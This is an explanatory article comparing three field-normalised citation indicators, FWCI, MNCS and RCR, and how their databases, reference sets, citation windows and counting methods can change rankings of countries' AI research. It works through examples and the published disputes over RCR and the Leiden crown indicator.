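# Why FWCI, MNCS and RCR can disagree about which countries lead in AI research

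## Why citation counts are adjusted for field, and how a paper is credited to a country

Comparisons of countries' strength in artificial intelligence (AI) research usually start with how many papers each country's researchers publish and how often other researchers cite them. These two measures can rank countries very differently. In Times Higher Education's *Which countries and universities are leading on AI research?* (2017), China ranked first for the number of AI papers published between 2011 and 2015, with about 41,000, but 34th for their average citation impact. Switzerland ranked first for impact, with 1,685 papers.

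Analysts who use only citations can still disagree about which countries lead, because there are several ways to turn citations into a score. Three common ones are Field-Weighted Citation Impact (FWCI), the Mean Normalised Citation Score (MNCS) and the Relative Citation Ratio (RCR). Each divides the citations a paper has received by the number expected for a similar paper, but they define "similar" differently.

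### What a citation count measures

A paper's citation count is the number of later works in a given database that include it in their reference lists. Researchers cite earlier work to credit a method, to give background, or sometimes to disagree. Ioannidis, Boyack and Wouters (2016) write in *Citation Metrics* that citations mean a work has attracted interest, but the reasons for that interest vary from paper to paper. Outright negative citations are fairly rare outside some of the social sciences. A greater worry is probably that a popular review article can be highly cited while spreading an unfounded opinion.

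Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters (2019), in *Citations, citation indicators, and research quality*, divided research quality into soundness, originality, scientific value and value to society. They concluded that citations reflect aspects of scientific impact and relevance, with important limitations, and that there was no evidence of a link to the other dimensions. A later study slightly qualifies this conclusion. Aksnes, Piro and Fossum (2023), in *Citation metrics covary with researchers' assessments of the quality of their works*, compared papers' citation counts with researchers' ratings of their own papers. On every dimension, higher-rated papers had more citations, most clearly for scientific importance, but the correlation was not very strong. The researchers may also have been influenced by citations when rating their work, since they may well have known which of their papers were highly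 cited.

So when Times Higher Education announced that China "lags on quality", it claimed more than its citation data could support. Treating citations as a measure of quality is common. The OECD's AI Policy Observatory sorts AI papers into low, medium and high "quality" by citations per year alone, though its methodological note, *OpenAlex*, concedes that citations are an imperfect measure. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, treats citations as a proxy for influence and explicitly not for quality, which is the safer reading.

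### Why raw counts mislead

Even as a measure of influence, a raw citation count is hard to interpret, because fields differ so much in how often their researchers cite one another. *Towards a new crown indicator* (Waltman, van Eck and colleagues, 2010) took the articles and reviews from 1999 in seven subject categories of Web of Science, a large citation database, and counted their citations through the end of 2008, excluding self-citations.

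| Field | Papers from 1999 | Average citations by end of 2000 | By end of 2003 | By end of 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry and molecular biology | 45,721 | 3.4 | 14.5 | 28.9 |
| Cardiac and cardiovascular systems | 11,332 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 20.9 |
| Analytical chemistry | 13,887 | 1.1 | 5.5 | 12.7 |
| Surgery | 22,230 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 12.3 |
| Economics | 7,346 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 9.4 |
| Applied physics | 24,675 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 8.8 |
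| Mathematics | 12,450 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

A 1999 biochemistry paper with 20 citations by 2008 would have only about 0.7 times its field's average, while a 1999 mathematics paper with 10 would have nearly three times its field's average. On raw counts, a country with many mathematicians would therefore look weak beside a country with many biochemists, even if their researchers were equally good. Mathematics papers get fewer citations partly because mathematicians write short reference lists. Adjusting for field is awkward for AI because its papers are spread over computer science, mathematics, engineering and biomedicine.

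Citation counts also depend on a paper's age. In all seven fields, average citations rose roughly linearly for ten years, so older papers tend to have more. Early counts are also a poor guide to later ones. For the mathematics papers, Waltman and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.25 between citations by the end of 1999 and citations by the end of 2008. Using citations by the end of 2000 instead raised the correlation to 0.59. For biochemistry, the figures were 0.55 and 0.79. Rankings that rely heavily on very recent papers, as AI rankings tend to, are therefore quite noisy.

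Citation counts also depend on the type of document. Reviews receive more citations than ordinary articles, while letters and editorials receive few. Conference papers receive fewer on average than journal papers, according to Szomszor, Adams and colleagues (2021) in *Interpreting Bibliometric Data*. Conferences are a major outlet for AI research.

### Expected citations and the "world average" of 1.0

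The usual remedy is to compare each paper with similar papers. In the standard version, a paper's expected citations are the average number received by all papers of the same document type, field and year, known as the reference set. The paper's normalised score is its actual citations divided by its expected citations.

Waltman and van Eck (2015), in *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method*, illustrate field normalisation with an imaginary world of four papers, all in one field, with 3, 6, 1 and 10 citations. Dividing each count by the group's average of 5 gives normalised scores of 0.6, 1.2, 0.2 and 2.0. These scores average exactly 1, as they would for any four counts divided by their own average, which is why the "world average" is 1.0. According to *Indicators* (2025), from Leiden University's Centre for Science and Technology Studies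 (CWTS), an MNCS of two means that a set of papers has been cited twice as much as the average for their field and year.

Adjusting for field treats every field as equally deserving, but Ioannidis and colleagues find it implausible that all fields contribute equally to knowledge. Some may attract more citations because the work in them is more fruitful. Similarly, a paper in the top 10% of a year of great progress may matter more than one in the top 1% of a stagnant year. An AI paper compared only with other AI papers therefore gets no credit for the boom in the field as a whole.

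The breadth of the reference set also matters. Ioannidis and colleagues warn that a very broad field combines subfields with different citation habits, while a very narrow one has too few papers for a precise comparison. Szomszor and colleagues, who work at the data company Clarivate, tested different reference sets on articles from British university psychology, biology and physics departments that expert panels had graded in 2001. They normalised each article's citations against its journal, its Web of Science category, and all papers in the subject. Citation scores rose with the experts' grades at some of these levels, but when the journal was the reference set, departments with different grades had similar scores.

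### The databases

An average also depends on which papers are in the database. Four databases matter for the three indicators:

- Scopus, owned by the publisher Elsevier, holds more than 100 million journal, book and conference records, according to Elsevier's *Overview of Scopus Custom Data* (2026), and supplies the data for Elsevier's FWCI.
- Web of Science, now owned by Clarivate, is an older and more selective set of citation indexes, and the one on which CWTS developed the MNCS.
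- OpenAlex is free and much larger. It started from a discontinued Microsoft database and, as OpenAlex's *How it's built* explains, draws on sources such as Crossref, PubMed and arXiv. It had 477 million works by OpenAlex's own count in January 2026.
- PubMed, run by the US National Library of Medicine, covers biomedicine and the life sciences. It is the home ground of the RCR and takes in only a slice of AI research.

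Waltman's *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) collected evidence on how much the choice of database matters. One comparison found that Scopus contained 97% of the 2005 publications in Web of Science, plus many more. Studies of oncology found that the extra journals tended to be nationally oriented and little cited, so including them could considerably lower some countries' averages. Across science as a whole, however, country results from the two databases correlated highly.

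That reassurance may not carry over to AI, where much work appears outside journals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, counts roughly 258,000 AI publications in 2024, of which about 62,000 appeared at conferences and a similar number in preprint repositories. In its current OpenAlex-based ranking of universities, CWTS calculates the MNCS only for "core" publications, which must come from a journal or book series, so it excludes anything that OpenAlex lists under conference proceedings.

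### How a paper becomes a country's paper

Databases assign papers to countries by the institutions where the authors work, not by the authors' nationality, so a paper by a Chinese citizen at a laboratory in California counts towards the American total. OpenAlex takes the institution from the paper or, if it is missing, infers it from the author's recent publications. It also gives Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau their own country codes, so "China" in Hung's figures means the mainland.

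The institution behind a paper is often unknown. Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39% of AI publications in 2024, and the OECD's observatory has affiliations for only about 51% of the AI papers it takes from OpenAlex. A country's share depends on whether these papers are counted in the total. Stanford HAI puts China's share of AI publications in 2024 at 17.8% with the unassigned papers included, but it would be about 29% without them. Hung, who counts only papers with known affiliations, gets nearly 36% for 2025 from the same database. The remaining difference presumably comes from the later year, a different definition of AI and a different way of counting joint papers.

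Papers with authors in more than one country are harder to credit. Suppose a paper has three authors, two at American institutions and one at a Chinese one. Full counting, which Stanford HAI uses, credits each country with one paper. Fractional counting divides one paper's credit between the countries. The United States gets two thirds and China one third if authors are weighted equally, or half each if countries are. Waltman and van Eck generally favour weighting by author or by address, since a country with nine of a paper's ten authors probably did more than half of the work.

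The choice affects citation averages as well as totals. In the imaginary world of four papers, country A wrote the papers that scored 0.6 and 1.2, country B wrote the one that scored 0.2, and the two wrote the 2.0 paper together. With full counting:

- A averages (0.6 + 1.2 + 2.0) / 3 = 1.27
- B averages (0.2 + 2.0) / 2 = 1.10

Every country in this world is above the world average, which makes little sense. With fractional counting the joint paper has a weight of one half for each country:

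- A averages (0.6 + 1.2 + 0.5 × 2.0) / 2.5 = 1.12
- B averages (0.2 + 0.5 × 2.0) / 1.5 = 0.80

Now the two averages, weighted by each country's number of papers, come to exactly 1. Full counting distorts the averages because it counts the most cited paper twice. This is typical of real data. Waltman and van Eck found that Web of Science papers from 2009 and 2010 tended to have higher normalised scores the more countries took part in them. They conclude that field-normalised indicators need fractional counting. Full counting is still useful for measuring how much research a country took part in.

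### Output, average impact and top papers

Countries can be ranked by how much they publish, how well their average paper is cited, or how many of the most cited papers they have. Waltman's review illustrates the difference with a group whose five papers have 14, 12, 3, 1 and 0 citations. The group has 30 citations in total and an average of 6 per paper. If "highly cited" means at least ten citations, two of its papers, or 40%, are highly cited.

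If the group publishes a sixth paper that gets 2 citations, its total rises to 32 and its number of highly cited papers stays at two. Its average falls to 5.3 and its highly cited share to 33%, even though nothing about the first five papers has changed. In the same way, a country whose output is growing fast can rise on totals while falling on averages. Country scores on FWCI, MNCS and RCR are normally averages.

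Averages can also depend heavily on a handful of papers, because most papers collect few citations and a few collect an enormous number. Many analysts therefore prefer the top-10% share, the proportion of a country's papers that are among the most cited tenth of their field and year. Every paper in that tenth counts equally, however many citations it has. The benchmark is 10%, compared with 1.0 for the average. Counting the *number* of top papers instead favours countries that publish more. Stanford HAI does this in its list of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2024, which includes 46 from the United States and 41 from China, with every country on a joint paper credited in full.

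A small country can have a high average citation score without being what people usually mean by a research leader. Szomszor and colleagues compared ten countries on Clarivate's field-normalised average, across all subjects, for 2010 to 2019. Sri Lanka scored 1.31, the same as the United States, with 13,068 papers against 6.8 million. Its yearly score peaked in 2015 and then dropped steeply, which they link to a small research economy that depends heavily on international collaboration.

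## How FWCI, MNCS and RCR score a single paper

Elsevier, CWTS and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, all divide a paper's citations by its expected citations. They differ in how many years of citations they count, which papers they treat as similar, and what a score of 1.0 stands for.

### FWCI in Scopus

Elsevier's help page *What is Field-weighted Citation Impact (FWCI)* defines FWCI as the citations an output received divided by those expected for outputs with the same subject field, document type and publication year. Elsevier calculates the score in SciVal, its tool for analysing research performance, from a copy of Scopus updated weekly. The count covers citations from the calendar year of publication and the three years after it. A paper's subject categories are those its journal has in Scopus.

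Elsevier's own worked example has three publications.

| | Article, 2009 | Review, 2010 | Erratum, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal category | Immunology | Immunology and parasitology | Parasitology |
| Citations in publication year | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Citations in next three years | 3 + 13 + 23 | 23 + 28 + 45 | Not yet known |
| Citations received | 41 | 108 | 0 |
| Expected citations | 18.09 | 17.76 | 0 |
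| FWCI | 2.27 | 6.08 | 0 |

Scopus held about 7,830 immunology articles from 2009, and they received about 141,665 citations over the same four years, an average of 18.09 each. The article's score is therefore 41 / 18.09 = 2.27, meaning it received 127% more citations than expected.

The review's journal has two categories, immunology and parasitology, in which reviews from 2010 averaged 26.50 and 13.35 citations. Elsevier combines these averages into 17.76 by a method explained below, so the review scores 108 / 17.76 = 6.08. Document type also matters, because the 2009 article would have scored only about 1.5 if it had been measured against the immunology reviews instead of other articles.

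Neither the erratum (a published correction) nor the eight or so others like it had been cited. Zero divided by zero is undefined, so Elsevier sets the score to 0. The FWCI of the set is the mean of the three scores, (2.27 + 6.08 + 0) / 3 = 2.78.

The fixed window is simple, but it gives a paper published in January almost four years to collect citations and one published in December little more than three. Elsevier compares both with the same average. Citations after the third year don't count, so a paper that other researchers take up in its sixth year gets no credit for those citations.

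Scopus also displays a percentile for each paper, which readers can easily mistake for FWCI. The percentile ranks the paper's raw citations against everything published in the same year, whatever the field. Elsevier points out that a paper can have an FWCI below 1.00 and still be in a high percentile. This is to be expected of a middling paper in a heavily cited field. *An FWCI decomposition of Science Foundation Ireland funding* (2026) notes that some papers with citations in Scopus have no FWCI.

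### FWCI in OpenAlex

OpenAlex calculates its own FWCI. According to OpenAlex's *Citations*, the calculation uses the same formula and four-year window as other databases, but different inputs.

The largest difference is probably coverage. OpenAlex includes many works that nobody cites, which lower the expected citations and so raise the score of any paper that does get cited. Suppose Scopus held 100 papers of some kind with an average of 10 citations, and OpenAlex held the same 100 plus 100 uncited ones. The average in OpenAlex would be 5, so a paper with 20 citations would score 2.0 in Scopus and 4.0 in OpenAlex. Real cases are less simple, since the additional works also cite other papers and so raise their citation counts.

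OpenAlex also assigns each work to a single subfield based on the work's own text, whereas Elsevier assigns fields by journal. A paper that applies a neural network to chest X-rays and appears in a radiology journal is a radiology paper in Scopus. OpenAlex could classify it as radiology or AI, and the two subfields may have quite different citation averages.

OpenAlex splits articles into journal articles and conference papers before it calculates the averages, so a paper from a machine learning conference is compared with other conference papers. It also usually dates a work by its first appearance online. If a paper went online in December 2022 and into a journal issue in March 2023, OpenAlex would normally compare it with papers from 2022 and count its citations through the end of 2025. A database that went by the date of the issue would compare it with papers from 2023 and count through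 2026.

The citation counts also differ. OpenAlex counts citations by matching reference lists to works it already holds, and it drops references to any others. Many of the publisher records it relies on contain no references, though it can recover some from open-access PDFs. In mid-2026 about 68% of its works had an FWCI. OpenAlex does not calculate one for types of work that nobody would expect to be cited, such as journal front matter, because they would distort institutions' averages.

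### MNCS

Strictly speaking, a single paper has no MNCS, because the M stands for "mean". A paper has only its normalised score, written c / e for citations over expected citations, and the MNCS of n papers is the average of those scores:

MNCS = (c₁/e₁ + c₂/e₂ + … + cₙ/eₙ) / n

Scopus's FWCI is a paper's citations divided by the world average for its field, year and publication type (*An FWCI decomposition of Science Foundation Ireland funding*). The formulas for FWCI and MNCS are nearly the same. Their scores differ because they use different data, field classifications and citation windows, and handle awkward cases differently.

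The erratum is one such case. When Waltman and colleagues set out the MNCS in 2010, they defined zero divided by zero as 1, reasoning that every paper is average in a field without citations. Under that rule, the mean of Elsevier's three publications would be about 3.1 instead of 2.78. In practice, CWTS worked only with articles, letters and reviews, so it would have excluded the erratum, and the mean would have been about 4.2. All three calculations use the same citations and averages.

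In 2010 CWTS usually took its fields from the subject categories of Web of Science, which, like those of Scopus, group whole journals. It compared each paper with others of the same document type, field and year. Waltman and colleagues did not fix a citation window, which they considered a practical matter that did not affect their theory, so analysts who use the MNCS choose their own. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), for example, applies it to citations after three years and again after ten. Readers can therefore infer less about the calculation from the name "MNCS" than from "FWCI".

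CWTS has since replaced its fields with 4,277 narrower ones. Web of Science has only about 250 subject categories. An algorithm assigns each paper to one of the new fields according to which papers cite which, as CWTS's *Fields* (2025) describes. Journals such as *Nature* and *PLOS ONE* publish work from many fields and so fit no single category, but an AI paper in *Nature* can now be compared with papers on the same topic.

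The main public source of MNCS values is the Leiden Ranking, CWTS's yearly comparison of universities. Its 2025 edition covered papers from 2020 to 2023 and counted citations up to the end of 2024. A paper from 2020 therefore had up to five calendar years to collect citations, and a paper from 2023 had two. FWCI gives every paper four, once enough time has passed. CWTS also:

- leaves out authors' citations of their own work, a step that does not appear in OpenAlex's FWCI formula;
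- uses only articles and reviews from journals, so conference papers do not count in the Web of Science edition;
- drops about a sixth of Web of Science publications, mostly because their journals are too national in scope or cite other international journals too little;
- describes the score as normalised for field and year only, which suggests that review articles now compete directly with ordinary ones.

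That last change would favour reviews, since they attract more citations. It could also favour a country whose researchers write many of them.

The 2026 edition, which CWTS released on 4 November, is the last to use Web of Science. From 2027 only the edition based on OpenAlex will remain, according to Leiden University's *CWTS takes next step in open research information transition* (2026). That edition has about 4,500 fields, built in the same way. CWTS's MNCS and OpenAlex's FWCI will then share a database, but a paper can still score differently on each because their fields, windows and eligible journals will still differ.

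### Papers that belong to two fields

Elsevier's review had two expected values, 26.50 and 13.35. Their ordinary average is 19.93, but Elsevier used their harmonic mean, 17.76, which is 2 divided by the sum of 1/26.50 and 1/13.35.

Waltman and colleagues explain it with an imaginary world of five papers and three fields, X, Y and Z.

| Paper | Field | Citations | Expected citations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
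| 1 | X | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 2 | X | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Y | 8 | 7 | 1.14 |
| 4 | Z | 6 | 6 | 1.00 |
| 5 | X and Y | 5 | ? | ? |

Paper 5 counts as half a paper in each of its fields. The average for X is (2 + 3 + 2.5) / 2.5 = 3, and the average for Y is (8 + 2.5) / 1.5 = 7. We still have to calculate the expected citation count for paper 5, which belongs to both fields.

These five papers are the whole world, so their scores should average exactly 1. They do with the harmonic mean of 3 and 7. Paper 5 then has 2 / (1/3 + 1/7) = 4.2 expected citations and a score of 1.19. With the ordinary average, paper 5 has 5 expected citations and a score of 1, and the five scores average 101/105, or about 0.96.

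Dividing by the harmonic mean of the two field averages gives the same result as scoring the paper separately in each field and averaging the scores. Paper 5 scores 5/3 in field X and 5/7 in field Y, which average to 1.19. Likewise, Elsevier's review has 108 citations, which is 4.08 times the immunology average and 8.09 times the parasitology average, so its score is 6.08.

The harmonic mean lies closer to the smaller of the two numbers, so a paper gains when one of its fields is little cited. An AI paper in a journal that Scopus lists under both computer science and mathematics could benefit. CWTS and OpenAlex no longer need the method for their own classifications, because each assigns a paper to only one field.

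### RCR, step by step

NIH researchers developed the RCR to compare papers without a fixed list of fields. Hutchins, Yuan and colleagues (2016) describe a five-step calculation in *Relative Citation Ratio (RCR)*. Suppose a paper on detecting tumours in medical scans was published in 2020 and had 10 citations by the end of 2025.

1. Divide the citations by the number of years since publication, without counting the publication year, when few citations arrive. Ten citations over five years make 2 a year, which is the paper's article citation rate.
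2. Find every paper that cites it, and collect everything else in their reference lists. This is the co-citation network. For this paper it might contain other work on scans, some tumour biology and some papers on neural networks.
3. Look up how often papers in each of those journals get cited per year, and take the average. A journal that appears twice counts twice. Suppose the result, the field citation rate, is 6.
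4. Take NIH-funded papers from the same year, set their own citation rates against their field rates, and fit a straight line. Suppose the line is 1 + 0.5 × field rate. The expected rate for this paper is 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 citations a year.
5. Divide the actual rate by the expected rate. The RCR is 2 / 4 = 0.5.

The paper receives half as many citations a year as the benchmark for its field.

The RCR uses a paper's co-citation network, the papers cited alongside it, because researchers who cite papers together have in effect decided that they belong together. Hutchins and colleagues also considered using the paper's own reference list or the papers that cite it. A reference list never changes, and the set of citing papers starts small and grows by only one with each citation. The co-citation network grew by about 18 papers per citation, so it soon became large enough to give a steady average.

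RCR's developers tested whether a paper's co-citation network is a good way to define its field. They found that the titles and abstracts of 1,397 papers were more similar to those of papers in their co-citation networks than to those of other papers in the same journals. They also calculated field rates for 35,837 papers from 2009 funded by R01 grants, NIH's standard award for projects that researchers propose themselves. Citation habits differ less within a field than between fields, so a good definition of a field should give rates that vary less. The variance was 3.4 with co-citation networks, 6.7 with citing papers and 16.1 with reference lists. Low variance is only indirect evidence, though, because a method that mixed fields together would also tend to give similar rates.

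Hutchins and colleagues averaged the citation rates of the co-cited papers' journals. Averaging the papers' own rates would be more direct, but one very famous paper could dominate a small network. Each journal's rate is much steadier because it already averages many papers.

Without the regression, the invented paper would score 2 / 6 = 0.33. Hutchins and colleagues added the regression because a ratio of 0.33 means little unless one knows what ratio is normal. The regression line can be fitted to any group of papers, and they suggest that a developing country might want to compare itself with other developing countries. NIH uses papers it has funded. It originally used 311,497 papers from R01 grants and now, according to NIH, uses all the papers it funds.

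Surkis and Spore (2018), in *The relative citation ratio*, illustrate the field adjustment with two 2013 papers that each had 27 citations. A genomics paper on overgrowth in fly tissue had an RCR of 1.3, while an ophthalmology paper on screening guidelines had an RCR of 3.7, because eye researchers cite one another much less.

Unlike FWCI and MNCS, the RCR can fall when a paper is cited, because each new citation adds to the co-citation network and can change the paper's field. If the invented tumour paper gained an eleventh citation in 2025, its rate would rise to 2.2 a year. But if the citing paper came from a field with highly cited journals and pushed the field rate above 6.8, the RCR would fall below 0.5. Such drops seem to be rare in medicine. Among more than 200,000 NIH-funded papers, fewer than 2% had any drop in RCR between 2012 and 2014, and only 0.2% had a drop of 0.1 or more.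 Nobody has shown the same for AI papers, which may move between fields more often because a method from one field often spreads to others.

Hutchins and colleagues also compared RCRs with expert ratings in three exercises, covering 2,193, 430 and 290 papers. Higher-rated papers tended to have higher RCRs. In the two smaller exercises, RCRs matched the reviewers' ratings about as closely as the reviewers' ratings matched one another, but the reviewers did not agree very much. The correlation between one reviewer's score and the average of two others was 0.32 in one of these exercises and 0.44 in the other.

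### What a score of 1.0 means

On FWCI and MNCS, a score of 1.0 represents the mean of the reference set. A few heavily cited papers pull that mean well above what a typical paper gets. *An FWCI decomposition of Science Foundation Ireland funding* relies on earlier findings that citation counts within a field approximately follow a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long upper tail, and that their variance is about 1.3 on the logarithmic scale. If so, the median paper would score about 0.52 and only about 28% of papers would score above 1.0, so an "average" FWCI would be a rather good result for one paper.

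The RCR can compare a paper with either the mean or the median of its benchmark. Suppose five NIH-funded papers in the same field receive 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 citations a year. Their mean is 6 and their median is 3, so a paper with 3 citations a year would score 0.5 against the mean and 1.0 against the median. Hutchins and colleagues used ordinary regression, which sets the mean at 1.0, for their own analyses and recommended it for large-scale comparisons by universities and funders. They recommended median regression, which sets the median at 1.0, for looking up single papers.

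NIH's public tool, iCite, sets an RCR of 1.0 at the median NIH-funded paper. Hutchins and colleagues set 1.0 at the mean in their 2016 article, so the median R01 paper from 2009 scored 0.63 there but scores about 1.0 in iCite. RCRs from the two sources are therefore on different scales.

Nor is 1.0 a world average. iCite includes many papers that NIH did not fund, and NIH publishes the distribution for both groups:

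| Percentile | RCR, NIH-funded papers | RCR, all papers in iCite |
|---|---|---|
| 20th | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| 50th | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 70th | 1.72 | 0.86 |
| 80th | 2.39 | 1.31 |
| 90th | 3.81 | 2.24 |
| 99th | 13.11 | 7.98 |

The median paper in the whole database has an RCR of 0.37, and a paper with an RCR of 1.0 scores higher than more than 70% of the others. Interpolating between the published percentiles gives a mean of roughly 0.9 for all papers and roughly 1.8 for NIH-funded ones. So a country whose biomedical papers average 1.0 is probably close to the world average and far below the NIH average, even though the median NIH-funded paper scores 1.0. The world mean RCR isn't fixed and could drift if NIH funded different work, whereas the world average FWCI is 1.0 by construction.

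The indicators can give the invented tumour paper different scores too. Suppose 8 of its 10 citations came by the end of 2023, and the average paper of its type, year and Scopus category also had 8. Its FWCI would be 1.0 and its RCR 0.5. Both scores would be correct. The gap could arise because its Scopus category includes many minor journals, while the papers cited alongside it come from prominent ones.

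### Very recent papers

New papers are a problem for all three indicators because they have had little time to be cited. If similar papers still average only 0.2 citations, for example, one citation gives a normalised score of 5. Waltman and colleagues warn that a few such papers can largely determine an MNCS and suggest leaving out the most recent papers.

Elsevier scores recent papers before their citation window closes. *Bibliometric benchmarking across astronomy journals* (2025) therefore treats FWCI values from 2022 onward as incomplete. By the end of 2026, the same caution applies to papers from 2024 onward, which include much of the AI research that people most want to compare. While the window is open, a paper's FWCI can fall even as it gains citations, if similar papers gain them faster.

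The Leiden Ranking allows at least one full year after publication for citations to accumulate. NIH is stricter with single papers, giving no RCR to one from the latest year unless it already has five citations. NIH also marks scores for the latest two years as provisional and withholds a provisional RCR above 1 if it is based on a single citation, according to its *iCite*. Preprints get no RCR unless they are in PubMed, which is another reason much AI work has none.

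### The dispute over the RCR's algorithm

Janssens, Goodman and colleagues (2017), in *A critical evaluation of the algorithm behind the Relative Citation Ratio (RCR)*, doubted nearly every step of the calculation. They thought the idea behind the RCR was attractive but the execution was not good enough for decisions about grants.

The RCR is based on a paper's citations per year. Most papers eventually stop attracting citations, so their rate falls as the years pass. A new paper's rate depends too much on its publication date. With the same citations, dividing by one year instead of two doubles the RCR, and even after five years a one-year difference changes it by 20%.

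They then questioned the definition of the field. Using data from an earlier study of 42 meta-analyses, they took the most cited article in each and looked at the papers cited alongside it, which make up its co-citation network. On average, 80% of these papers had appeared with the article in only one reference list. Papers that often appeared with it were on the same topic, but most of the rest were not. A paper introducing an AI method that thousands of researchers use in passing would presumably have a network with an even wider mix of topics.

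Another concern was that the journal rates are essentially journal impact factors, which cover only the first two years after publication. Using them to judge a fifteen-year-old paper assumes that papers keep collecting citations at their early pace. If citations slow down, the expected rate is too high and the old paper's score is too low.

Finally, Janssens and colleagues examined the regression. If the field rate were already a good estimate of a paper's expected citations, the line would barely change it, with an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1. The intercepts ranged from 0.12 to 1.95 and the slopes from 0.50 to 0.78, depending on the year. The line used for the tumour paper, with an intercept of 1 and a slope of 0.5, falls within these ranges and cut the expected rate from 6 to 4. With a field rate of 1, it would have raised the expected rate to 1.5. An adjustment of this size makes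 papers look better in highly cited fields, and worse in little-cited ones, than the field rate alone would.

Hutchins, Hoppe and colleagues (2017), in *Additional support for RCR*, called these concerns unfounded. They tried counting only papers cited alongside the original at least twice. This changed the field rates by no more than 5%, but it shrank the networks drastically and made the rates less stable. To address the concern about old papers, they tracked the scores of NIH-funded papers published in 1991 for each year from 1992 to 2014. The scores were very stable, and those that changed much usually rose. They added that Janssens and colleagues had proposed no workable alternative.

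The reply is convincing on the miscellaneous papers and on ageing. If removing 80% of the network hardly changes the field rate, it probably doesn't matter much that many of those papers are off topic, although the 5% figure comes from what Hutchins and colleagues call preliminary testing. The evidence on ageing is direct, but it comes from biomedical papers from one year, and AI methods may go out of date faster.

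The reply did not address the size of the regression adjustment, and that criticism seems to stand. It is also the criticism most relevant to comparing countries. The regression line is fitted to NIH-funded papers, most of them American and nearly all biomedical, and there is no particular reason it should suit a Chinese paper on computer vision.

### The indicators side by side

The table shows how each indicator's provider now calculates it. Published studies often change one or more of these settings, most often the database or the window.

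| | FWCI (Elsevier) | FWCI (OpenAlex) | MNCS (Leiden Ranking) | RCR (NIH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Scopus | OpenAlex | Web of Science or OpenAlex; OpenAlex only from 2027 | PubMed |
| Reference set | Same year, document type and journal category | Same year, type and subfield, with the subfield taken from the text | Same year and narrow field, with fields built from citation links | Papers cited alongside it, represented by their journals' citation rates |
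| Window | Publication year plus three | Publication year plus three | To the end of the year after a four-year publication period | All years since publication, as a yearly rate |
| Benchmark | Mean of the reference set | Mean of the reference set | Mean of the reference set | Median NIH-funded paper from the same year, adjusted for field |
| Meaning of 1.0 | World average for similar papers in Scopus | World average for similar papers in OpenAlex | World average for similar papers in the journals CWTS includes | As many citations a year as the typical NIH-funded paper in a similar field |

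## What the mathematics shows about averaging paper scores for authors and countries

An FWCI, MNCS or RCR summarises perhaps fifty papers for an author and thousands for a country. Analysts usually calculate it by taking the mean of the papers' normalised scores. CWTS used a different method for years, and the argument that led it to change explains much about what these averages mean.

### Two orders of averaging

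Take n papers, where c stands for a paper's citations and e for its expected citations. The ratio of averages divides all the citations by all the expected citations:

(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)

For more than a decade before 2010, CWTS used this formula for its main measure, the "crown indicator" or CPP/FCSm (citations per publication divided by the mean field citation score). The MNCS instead normalises each paper first, then averages the resulting ratios.

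Henk Moed and colleagues at Leiden published a small example in 1995. *Caveats for the journal and field normalizations in the CWTS ("Leiden") evaluations* (Opthof and Leydesdorff, 2010) later used it to argue against the method.

| Paper | Citations | Expected citations | Normalised score | Weight in the ratio of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 23.7 | 0.72 | 68% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.0 | 1.33 | 9% |
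| 3 | 6 | 4.1 | 1.46 | 12% |
| 4 | 8 | 4.1 | 1.95 | 12% |

The ratio of averages is 35 / 34.9 = 1.00, which makes the group average. The average of the four scores is 1.37, which puts the group well above average.

The two results differ because the ratio of averages weights each paper's score by its expected citations, with the weights shown in the last column. A paper's score times its expected citations equals its citations, since (c/e) × e = c, so the ratio of averages is a weighted average of the four scores. Paper 1 comes from a heavily cited field, so it has 68% of the weight, and its low score pulls the group's result down to 1.00.

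The choice can also reverse a ranking. Waltman and colleagues imagine two research groups, A and B, each with 100 papers in subfield X and 100 in subfield Y.

| | Expected citations per paper | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subfield X | 10 | 1,000 citations, score 1.00 | 2,200 citations, score 2.20 |
| Subfield Y | 20 | 4,000 citations, score 2.00 | 2,400 citations, score 1.20 |
| Ratio of averages | | 5,000 / 3,000 = 1.67 | 4,600 / 3,000 = 1.53 |
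| Average of ratios | | 1.50 | 1.70 |

Group A wins on the ratio of averages because it is strong in Y, which counts double. If researchers in Y cited one another a quarter as often, both actual and expected citations in Y would fall to a quarter of their current levels. Each group's score in each subfield would stay the same, and so would the averages of ratios. But the ratios of averages would become 1.33 for A and 1.87 for B, and B would win. A method meant to remove differences in citation habits should not change the winner when only those habits change.

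Waltman and colleagues also show how the choice of average could change a funding decision. In their example, a science faculty has 100 chemistry papers with 5 expected citations each and 100 physics papers with 10 each, and both departments score exactly 1.0. New equipment would raise either the chemists' score to 1.8 or the physicists' to 1.6. Under the ratio of averages, the faculty would score 1.27 by helping the chemists and 1.40 by helping the physicists, so it would buy the equipment for the physicists. Under the average of ratios, it would score 1.40 by helping the chemists and 1.30 by helping the physicists, so it would choose the chemists.

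The ratio of averages is still the right method for some purposes. Income per head in the European Union, for example, is total income divided by total population, because averaging the national figures would give Malta as much weight as Germany. With citations, however, the ratio of averages counts a paper in a heavily cited field for more than one in a little-cited field, which it shouldn't do if the purpose is to remove field differences.

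### The dispute over the crown indicator

In *Lifting the crown*, Lundberg (2007) had already proposed normalising each paper separately. The issue became a public dispute in 2010, when Opthof and Leydesdorff criticised CWTS for dividing one average by another instead of averaging the ratios for individual papers.

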